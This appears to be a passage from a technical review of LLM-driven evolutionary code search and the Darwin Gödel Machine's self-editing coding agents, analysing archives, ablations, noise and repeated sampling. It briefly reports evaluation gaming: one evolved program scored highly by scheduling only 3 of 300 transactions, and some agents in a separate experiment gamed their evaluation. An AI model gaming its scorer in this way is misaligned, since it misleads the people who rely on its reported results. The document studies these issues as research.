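In the table of ten positions, a search without an archive could restart from a random position. Four of the ten, +2 to +5, lead uphill to 50, so the search would need 2.5 starts on average. Restarting works only if a fresh start can land beyond the dip. If the versions beyond it take many accumulated edits to produce, every fresh start will land near 0. Language models make fresh starts more attractive, because they can often write a fairly good program from a description alone.

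Fresh starts also use fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for one written from scratch. The prompt for an edit includes the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Comparing methods by the number of programs they try therefore lets evolution use about six times as many tokens.

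The researchers compared three evolutionary systems against independent sampling on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini. They ran each system 40 times per task, with 200 rounds per run. In the results below, 1.00 means the best program from evolution scored the same as the best from sampling.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
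| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long series of possible improvements, in which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. They describe all the margins as lower bounds because the comparison ended when the samples ran out. By then, sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, while evolution was still improving.

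Evolution's apparent fivefold lead on transaction scheduling came from a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which the scorer accepted as valid. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the lead fell to 2%.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine maths problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second baseline, which showed the model a random selection of error-free programs from the previous batch, whatever their scores, did so on six. Since this baseline also builds on weak programs, its success is evidence against elaborate rules for choosing which programs to build on, but not against keeping those that score worse.

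Reformulating the problem made more difference than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower scores are better, all three methods reached 0.3521. The researchers, working outside the search, then made an enabling change by reformulating the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the design of agent scaffolds, which is closer to self-improvement. When they re-evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times on competition maths questions, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold found by independent sampling. The apparent differences between search methods had come largely from noisy scoring.

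Their maths comparison used a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, which makes its rankings uncertain. In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved and colleagues found that the system that came last on the broadcast-planning task when each had one run came first when each had 40. The best balance between restarts and longer runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on the server task, one system did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, and another with 36 runs of 22.

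### Keeping weaker versions or only the best

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a search with no archive. It prompts a language model for many edits of the best program so far, replaces that program if one of the edits scores at least as high, and repeats. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, the search reached 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Erdős, but reached 96% of AlphaEvolve's score on a problem about sets of integers.

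Beck and colleagues then tried several ways of adding an archive on the Erdős problem. They kept several top programs, mixed in random or deliberately dissimilar earlier ones, or ran separate subpopulations. None of these helped, and average results got worse. But the researchers chose this problem for the tests because it needed the fewest rounds of improvement, so long lineages had the least chance to matter.

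Keeping only the best version can work even when worse versions lie between it and a better one, if the edits are large enough to skip them. A language model can change several parts of a program at once. If one edit could move five positions in the table, a search could jump from 20 to 50 without testing the versions in between. Hill Sampling also accepts ties, so it can drift among versions with equal scores, as lineages in Avida did through neutral mutations.

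*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports the opposite result for circle packing. In its ablation, weighted random sampling of parents from the archive beat both hill climbing and random search, and rejecting near-duplicate programs improved results further. The two findings may be compatible, because an archive might reduce the number of attempts needed even if a simpler search gets just as far with many more. Hill Sampling's record took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about 7,200 in all, while ShinkaEvolve's published run took 150 generations. The models and prompts also differed, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the archive saved attempts.

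Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, reported in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tested 30 search procedures with four language models on three maths problems, for 12 combinations of model and problem, and generated more than 3.1 million model outputs. Every procedure got the same number of outputs, and the baseline always edited the best program so far.

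Choosing parents from a larger set of top programs gave no significant gain for any combination. The most successful procedure picked a parent from the entire history 20% of the time and otherwise used the best program. In 91% of simulated comparisons, it beat the baseline on most of the 12 combinations. The complete OpenEvolve recipe, with its grid of elites and separate populations, did so in only 3%.

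This result mildly supports keeping weak versions. The highest-scoring programs are probably closely related, so an archive of them adds little variety, whereas the full history includes programs that differ more. However, the advantage was no longer significant after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the many procedures they tested ($p = 0.68$).

They also found that scores halfway through a run predicted final scores well, with a rank correlation above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the best score so far can never fall. But stopping weak runs early and giving their budget to stronger ones raised the average final score from 84.5% to as much as 85.8%. This policy should do badly on a strongly deceptive problem, because it would stop runs that were still in the dip, but these three problems do not seem to be strongly deceptive.

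An archive can also do harm if the improver has to read all of it. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) had a language model design agents to answer questions. The winning designs averaged 52.2% on test questions when the model's prompt included every earlier design, 55.9% when it included only the seven initial designs, and 55.2% when it included the seven best so far. With three runs per method, the last two scores are too close to rank, but neither supports putting the whole archive in the prompt.

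In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the variety in an archive is wasted because its branches can't learn from each other. In their system, two parent agents share their code changes and task logs before each produces a child. The system solved 71.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 56.7% after evolving a similar number of agents. They also changed how the system chooses parents, so the gap can't be attributed to sharing alone.

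In most of these tests, the program being improved has no effect on the system improving it. A program that packs circles, for example, doesn't change the language model that edits it. But when an agent rewrites itself, a tool acquired by a low-scoring version can help write every later change, which gives weak versions another way to be valuable. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine performed worse without its archive, but we can't tell from one system how general the benefit is.

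### When an archive should pay

Let $g$ be the expected gain from following a line of work until it produces a new best version or the search gives up, and $c$ the cost of all the attempts along the way. Returning to an older version is worthwhile when

$$\frac{g_{\text{older}}}{c_{\text{older}}} > \frac{g_{\text{best}}}{c_{\text{best}}}.$$

In the table, more work around the version that scores 28 gains nothing, while four tests starting from the version that scores 18 gain 22 points. A search doesn't have these values in advance, but it can detect when its best version has stopped improving. Older versions then become relatively more attractive starting points.

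The older version also has to provide something that a fresh start or a large edit can't. This is most likely when good versions depend on many accumulated changes and a single edit can't get past the dip in scores. If a language model can write an equally good program from scratch with a sixth of the tokens, sampling new programs is the better use of the budget.

The search needs enough budget to keep testing a weak line until its scores recover. A search that returned to the version scoring 18 with only two tests left would find versions scoring 15 and 22, and would have done better to stop at 28. A large archive makes this problem worse by spreading the same budget over more lines, unless the search can predict which versions will have good descendants.

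Finally, the stored versions need to differ in ways that affect which improvements they can lead to. Ten near-copies of the best program will get stuck where it does. One version that scores 18 but can run its own tests may lead to more progress than all ten, if the search returns to it or copies the tool into a stronger lineage.

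## How did the Darwin Gödel Machine build on its own changes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent that edits its own code to produce new versions, which can then edit themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best version's score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute the rise to self-editing and to an archive that keeps weaker versions. They have released the full logs, so other researchers can check how much later changes relied on earlier ones.

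The first agent had two tools, one that ran shell commands and one that could display or overwrite only whole files. Its base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the run. The researchers also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. In that run, the agents used o3-mini to solve the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their own code.

### From a failed task to a new agent

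Each iteration pairs a parent from the archive with something to fix. On Polyglot, this is always a task that the parent failed, chosen at random. On SWE-bench, it may instead be one of three general goals that the researchers wrote. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the logs and describes how the system decides:

1. If at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch (no code change at all), there is a 25% chance that the goal is to fix that.
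2. Otherwise, there is a 25% chance that the goal is to deal with randomness in the agent's results.
3. Otherwise, if the parent failed a task after running out of room in the model's context, there is a 25% chance that the goal is to fix that.
4. Otherwise, the system picks a failed task at random.

A parent with both problems therefore gets a failed task in only $0.75^3$, or 42%, of cases.

When the parent fails a task, another model, o1, reads the parent's code, its log of the attempt, its patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. o1 then writes a feature request for one improvement, and is instructed not to make it specific to that task. The parent implements the request in its own code without seeing the failure that prompted it. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, answers could leak into the new agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no hard-coded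 solutions, although some agents in a separate experiment gamed their evaluation.

The system can therefore improve only part of its own improvement process. A parent may get better at implementing a request, but o1 always writes the request, using the same instructions. The rules for choosing parents and keeping children are also fixed.

Testing a child agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so the system tests in stages. It uses the first ten tasks to check that the child can still edit code. If the child can, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. The system adds any child that still works to the archive, whatever its score. It would therefore keep a working agent that gained a test-running tool even if the agent's score fell from 20 to 18.

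### Choosing a parent

Surviving in the archive is useful only if the search returns to that version. Let $\alpha_i$ be an agent's score as a fraction, and $n_i$ the number of its children that work. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. The first factor favours high scores. It is 0.5 for an agent that scores 50%, and falls steeply below that. The second favours agents that the search has explored less.

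An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of $0.5 \times 1/5 = 0.10$. An agent that scores 30% and has no working children has a weight of $1/(1 + e^2) = 0.119$, so the search is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

The rule would also have helped in the earlier table of ten positions, where the path to 50 led through a version that scored 18. If those scores were percentages, a version at 18 with no children would have a weight of 0.039, compared with 0.100 for a version at 28 with no children. Once the version at 28 had two working children, its weight would fall to 0.033, and the search would be more likely to choose the version at 18. Broken children don't count, so a parent can produce many of them without its weight falling.

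### The best agent's lineage

Six changes led from the first agent to the one that scored best on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues published the code for each change, so readers can see what it altered and which earlier code it extended.

| Change | What the agent could now do | Code it extended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try again, up to three attempts in all, if its patch was empty or changed only test files | Original main routine |
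| 2 | View selected lines of a file | Original editor |
| 3 | Replace one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file | Editor from change 2 |
| 4 | Summarise older messages when a conversation got too long for the model | Original code for calling the model |
| 5 | Produce up to three valid patches, run tests on each, and have a model choose one | Retry loop from change 1 |
| 6 | Show each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results, and choose by test score unless there is a tie | Selection routine from change 5 |

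Changes 1, 5 and 6 each built on the one before. Change 1 introduced a loop that stopped at the first valid patch. Change 5 kept the loop and its validity check but made it continue until it had three candidates or ran out of attempts. Change 6 used the earlier candidates as information for the next one. This would have been little use before change 5, because the agent never made another attempt after producing a valid patch.

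The starting code already contained functions for running a project's tests, scoring the results and choosing between patches, but its main routine made a single attempt and didn't use them. Change 5 connected these functions to the retry loop, much as Arthur and Polak's model built new circuits from existing ones.

Three of the changes also closely match the goals the researchers wrote. Change 1 deals with empty patches, change 4 with overlong conversations, and change 5 with randomness, since several attempts give an agent more than one chance at a good answer. Diagnosing an individual task could have led to the same ideas. But people had identified these weaknesses before the search began, so the system didn't necessarily discover them itself.

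The best Polyglot agent had a shorter lineage of four changes:

- It gained up to three attempts, with the test results from earlier attempts in the prompt.
- Its editor gained line-by-line viewing, text replacement, insertion and undo.
- The insertion command changed so that new text went after the chosen line instead of before it.
- It began to produce more detailed reports of which tests had failed and why.

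In both lineages, the agent gained repeated attempts before it had a better editor, so adding a retry loop doesn't depend on fine editing.

The change to the insertion command also had a drawback, because the command could no longer add text above the first line of a file. The change remained in the best agent despite this, so a change can be part of a successful lineage without having contributed to its success.

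#### The two dips

Two agents in the best SWE-bench lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, writes in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that some weaker ancestors were instrumental in finding features that led to breakthroughs.

Two dips in six steps are not unusual, though. Rong He found that a typical edit in this run fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Edits raised the score by 1.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 44% of edits lower the measured score.

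Some of the falls in score may be noise, because the system tests each agent only once. Using the run that always edited the latest version, He estimates that repeating a test could shift a score by about 3.3 points (one standard deviation).

### Node 24

Zhang and colleagues identify node 24 in the agents' family tree as a key innovation from which many later versions descended. It changed the editing command to replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, which matches change 3 in the table.

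The ability to edit part of a file is a plausible enabling capability, because the agent uses the same editor on benchmark tasks and on its own code. With the original editor, an agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, and any mistake could break something unrelated. That risk would grow as the agent added features and its files got longer. A better editor could therefore raise the benchmark score and also make every later self-edit more reliable.

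Another agent, node 6, tried to solve the same problem by keeping the original command and adding options for smaller edits. It scored 23.3%, compared with 40.5% for node 24. Zhang and colleagues use these two agents to show that two implementations of one idea can perform very differently, which is a reason to let the search try an idea more than once.

But the 17-point gap may not be due to the editors alone. The scores correspond to 14 of 60 tasks and 81 of 200, so the two agents weren't tested on the same set of tasks. If node 24 is change 3, it had also inherited the retry loop and the ability to view selected lines.

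Node 24's many descendants are also weak evidence, because the search favours high-scoring agents as parents. A childless agent that scores 40.5% has a selection weight of 0.279, nearly six times that of a childless agent that scores 20%. Node 24 would need five working children before its weight fell to that of the childless agent at 20%. It would therefore have had many descendants even if its editor had made no difference to later edits, and they would tend to score well simply because they inherited its code.

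Nobody seems to have published a test that removes node 24's new editor. Taking it out of the best agent would show how much the final score depends on it, but not whether it helped produce the later changes. To test that, researchers could have node 24's descendants use the old editor when they edit themselves and the new one on benchmark tasks. If fewer of their children worked, or if the children improved less, the new editor would have been an enabling capability for self-improvement.

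Researchers could also restart the search several times from node 24 and from its parent, as Blount and colleagues did with frozen bacteria. Zhang and colleagues released the code needed to run the system, but replays on SWE-bench would be expensive. Testing an equivalent change on Polyglot would be cheaper, since 60 tasks there cost about $5.

### What self-editing and the archive added

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions. In one, the first agent made all the edits to its descendants. Another always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The third had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked.

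| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the fixed improver, the system still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the improver to change. An unchanged agent could implement the changes o1 proposed, and the search could keep and build on the better results. Self-editing accounts for at most the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

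The last row removes both the archive and any preference for better agents, so it can't show that the archive alone is far more important than self-editing. A system that always edits its latest agent keeps no old versions and accepts every working child, however badly it scores. The fairer test of keeping weaker versions is the search that always edits the best agent, which finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot. This gives some support to exploring weaker versions, though Hill Sampling and other recent searches for better programs did well without doing so.

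The comparisons can't show whether self-editing and the archive make each other more useful, because the paper doesn't include a result for a system with neither. The interaction formula from the evolution experiments needs that fourth result.

#### One run of each version

Each SWE-bench result comes from a single run. The researchers repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed improver's 28.0% is well below that, so a lucky run of the full system is unlikely to explain the benefit of self-editing on Polyglot. But the fixed improver ran only once and could have been unlucky.

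On SWE-bench, the uncertainty appears to be larger. Rong He simulated each run thousands of times, assuming that individual edits may help or harm but have no effect on average. The simulations used the system's selection rules, together with the variation between edits, the measurement noise and the share of working children estimated from the logs.

| SWE-bench run | Average measured change per edit | Best score observed | Best score in simulations: median (5–95% range) |
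|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% (37–65%) |
| Fixed improver | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% (31–59%) |
| Always edits the latest agent | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% (23–27%) |

The ranges for the first two rows overlap so much that the 11-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The simulations also show that the best score can rise by 30 points even if edits don't improve the score on average, because the search keeps returning to agents that happened to improve. This rise doesn't require one change to make another possible.

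He took the simulations' settings from the same runs they reproduce, so the close match doesn't prove that the system worked this way. But it means that the rising curve alone is poor evidence for enabling capabilities.

#### Unequal costs

The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the fixed-improver run and the run without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The researchers matched the runs by number of iterations, not by budget. The fixed improver gained 19 points for about $10,000, and the full system gained 11 points more than that for about $12,000 more.

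For the same money, the fixed improver could have run roughly twice as long. Zhang and colleagues report that its progress slowed early, so the extra iterations might not have closed the gap. They argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable if the full system would have kept improving in a longer run, but they leave that question open.

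The best agent can also use more compute on each task, since it makes up to three attempts, tests them and sometimes uses a model to choose between them. It would also be useful to test the first agent with three attempts and the same selection method added by hand. If that agent scored close to 50%, most of the gain would come from a familiar technique rather than a long series of changes.

### Did the agents get better at editing themselves?

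Sakana AI says that better performance on coding tasks means the system "has also gotten better at improving itself". This claim is plausible because self-editing is also a coding task, but it needs a separate test.

Self-editing agents produced more children that worked, which gave the search more candidates to choose from. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the full system's 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) for the fixed improver.

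The gap also widened over time. Rong He, whose counts differ slightly from those in the original paper, found that the share of working children rose from 43% in the first half of the full run to 55% in the second. With the first agent as the fixed improver, the share fell from 42% to 23%. That agent was more likely to produce broken children when it edited higher-scoring agents. Its whole-file editor may be part of the reason, but the logs don't isolate the editor's effect.

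This comparison is the best evidence that the system built on its own changes. The two improvers started at almost the same level, but only one remained reliable as the code changed. Some of the changes the agents inherited probably helped them make later ones.

But the edits that worked didn't become more valuable. He found no sign that higher-scoring parents produced larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. Self-editing seems to have preserved the agents' ability to make changes without making each change more powerful. That fits the design, because an unchanged o1 decided which changes the agents would implement.

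Producing fewer broken children can speed up a search only so much. If 43% of attempts already work, raising the share to 100% gives 2.3 times as many working children. Any further speedup has to come from better edits.

#### Did edits fix the failures that prompted them?

Agents might also learn from particular failures. He tested this with an idea from a 1943 experiment on whether bacterial mutations respond to the conditions that favour them. The system picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random, so an edit that makes no use of that failure should fix it about as often as it fixes the parent's other failures.

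Across 145 edits from six runs on the two benchmarks, 12 fixed the chosen task, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen task and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If seeing a failure had raised its chance of repair by ten percentage points, the test would have found a significant effect 96% of the time.

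The failures may still have been useful to o1 despite this result. Its instructions call for general improvements, and this test wouldn't detect an edit that helps equally with every failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures each led o1 to propose an editor that can change a range of lines. Such a proposal may be valuable, but o1 could probably have made it after reading almost any log from the first agent.

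In a separate experiment, He had a small language model revise its own written instructions after seeing one failed question and the correct answer. The revisions clearly helped with the chosen question, fixing it 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other failed questions. Yet the overall score fell by an average of 19 points, because the model now got many questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Responding to a particular failure therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent.

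### How far the gains transfer

A scaffold's score might rise only because the scaffold suits one model or one set of test problems. The choice of test problems seems to have inflated the gains on Polyglot. The score rose by 24 points (from 14.0% to 38.0%) on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 points (from 14.2% to 30.7%) on the full benchmark.

The 50% on SWE-bench comes from tasks that the search used, so it may be inflated in the same way. All 200 tasks come from three software projects, and about three-quarters come from one of them, the web framework Django. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same base model.

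Zhang and colleagues then put other base models into the first and best agents from each run.

| Benchmark | Base model | First agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
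| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The changes raised all three models' scores on SWE-bench, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first agent, but the same changes then raised its score by 10.5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The changed scaffold seems to have let the newer model use abilities that it had little chance to use in the first agent. The value of a change can therefore depend on the base model as well as on other changes to the scaffold.

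On Polyglot, the benefit almost disappeared with the Claude models. The gains were about one point, which is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that these results also show improvements generalising across models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in the first agent than o3-mini did in the best one. The search may mainly have corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

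Transfer between the benchmarks was uneven too. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent. In another run, an agent evolved using only Polyglot's Python tasks also did much better than the first agent on tasks in other languages.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench Verified's problems, which come from public projects, are probably in the models' training data. Memorisation alone can't explain why the best agent did so much better than the first, because both used the same model. But more attempts and better tools could give the model more chances to reproduce a solution it had seen. The SWE-bench agent's 28.9% on Polyglot is therefore better evidence of general coding ability than its 50% on SWE-bench, since models are less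 likely to have trained on Polyglot and the search never selected that agent for its Polyglot score.

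## Why do sampling and selection raise the value of other changes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent makes several attempts at a task, tests them and submits one. Making several attempts is called repeated sampling, and the test, judge or vote that picks one of them is called a selector. Sampling and selection each depend on the other to be useful. They don't improve any single attempt, but together they change how much other improvements are worth.

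### Coverage and the selector

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is correct is

$$C_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Coverage is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and coding benchmarks usually report it as pass@k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, five attempts all fail 17% of the time, so coverage is 0.83.

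The agent still has to submit one answer. If the selector picks a correct answer with probability $q$ whenever one exists, the agent's score is $qC_k$. The score is 0.50 with $q = 0.6$ and 0.67 with $q = 0.8$.

| | Random choice | Selector with q = 0.6 | Selector with q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Five attempts | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A better selector adds nothing when there is only one attempt, because there is nothing to choose between. With five attempts, raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.17. The interaction formula from the evolution experiments gives the same number, $0.67 - 0.50 - 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.17$, so the whole benefit of the better selector depends on sampling.

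Sampling depends just as much on the selector. If each attempt is correct 30% of the time, a random choice among five is also correct 30% of the time. At least one of the five is correct 83% of the time, so a random choice has $q = 0.30/0.83$, or 0.36, where $q$ is the chance of picking a correct attempt when there is one. Five attempts beat one only if the selector's $q$ is higher than 0.36.

Sampling also changes the value of improvements that raise $p$. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.10 with one attempt, but only 0.05 with five attempts and $q = 0.6$, because coverage was already high. Going from 0.05 to 0.15 also adds 0.10 with one attempt, but 0.20 with five. In general, a small increase in $p$ is worth

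$$qk(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times as much as it would be with one attempt. In this example, the factor is above 1 when $p$ is below about 0.24. Sampling therefore favours changes that give an agent some chance on tasks it rarely solves over changes that make it more reliable on tasks it often solves.

The drop from 0.10 to 0.05 is probably too large, because the calculation holds $q$ fixed. A selector is usually more likely to pick a correct answer when more of the attempts are correct. If the selector chooses at random, for instance, raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.10 to the chance of a correct final answer, however many attempts the agent makes.

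*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports results for two coding models that each made 16 attempts at real software problems. With attempts chosen at random, the models scored 22.6% and 39.6%, a difference of 17.0 points. With perfect selection they would have scored 51.4% and 65.6%, which narrows the difference only slightly, to 14.2 points. Perfect selection would have added 26 to 29 points to either model, more than switching from the weaker model to the stronger one.

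### Unequal tasks and repeated mistakes

The calculation assumed that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 and can't solve the rest at all. Its average success rate is still 0.3, but five attempts now give coverage of only 0.49. A selector with $q = 0.6$ scores 0.30, no better than one attempt, and raising $q$ to 0.8 adds 0.10 instead of 0.17.

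Unequal difficulty has this effect because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. In this example, if the first attempt fails, the chance that the second succeeds falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

Repeated sampling can help much less when some problems are far harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems from the maths benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

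Researchers therefore estimate coverage separately for each task and then take the average. If $C$ of $N$ recorded attempts are correct, the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one correct answer is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

For example, if three of ten attempts are correct, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.92. Putting the observed 30% into $1-(1-p)^5$ would give 0.83, and this method underestimates coverage on average.

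On a single task, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially. With $p = 0.3$, two more attempts roughly halve it. Averaged over a benchmark, it falls much more slowly, because the tasks that remain unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this pattern to a long tail of problems with very low success rates. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero, then for large $k$

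$$1 - \text{pass@}k \propto k^{-\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more very hard tasks. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts. At that point, a new tool that makes some of the hard tasks easier may be worth more than a large increase in sampling.

Attempts can also fail together because the agent keeps repeating the same mistake. Suppose that on half of the original tasks, all five attempts take the same approach and give the same answer. Coverage on those tasks is 0.30 instead of 0.83, and average coverage across all the original tasks falls to 0.57.

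Using a second model helps less when it fails on the same problems as the first. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, on the same maths problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, but would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent. Different agents also share weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, including 26 that none of 175 submitted systems solved and 67 that fewer than 5% of the systems solved.

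A second system helps if it does better on the tasks that the first keeps failing, which gives weaker versions another kind of value. Suppose one version of an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks, and a modified version solves 18, including 8 that the original can't solve. Replacing the original would lose 2 tasks, but running both and always choosing the right version would solve 28. A real selector would sometimes choose the wrong one. Many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits seemed to have such mixed effects, although part of the difference was random variation between runs.

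### When wrong answers pass the test

A fixed value of $q$ also hides how selectors fail. Suppose the selector is a test that accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The agent submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if none pass. Iyengar shows that the score after $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^k\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

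Here $a$ is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that it is accepted at all. Their ratio, $a/s$, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts can't raise the score above it. With $p = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the limit is 0.66.

| Attempts | Coverage | Score | Score divided by coverage (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
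| 2 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The value of $q$ falls because every extra attempt gives another wrong answer a chance to pass.

With one attempt, the test lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.27, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and the agent has no other to submit. Iyengar found the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged an agent's patches. Rejecting patches that scored below a fixed threshold cut the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best selector depends on how many attempts the agent makes. A planning method that Iyengar fitted to sample data chose no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

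Making the test more accurate raises the score more as the number of attempts increases. In the example, halving $f$ to 0.1 adds nothing to the score with one attempt, 0.08 with five, and 0.14 with an unlimited number.

In Iyengar's data on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, better selection also helped more when there were more attempts. Accepting answers by majority vote over nine calls to a pool of language-model judges, instead of by a single call, improved selection by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

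On a set of 500 MATH problems, however, the extra judging changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. A majority vote lowers the limit on the score if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. On MATH, the vote multiplied the rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for correct ones. On GPQA, it multiplied the rate by 0.75 for wrong answers and 1.07 for correct ones.

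#### Why the errors increase with more attempts

Differences in difficulty between tasks make the problem worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then checked it with a much larger set. Among the programs that passed the small set, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts were mostly at hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

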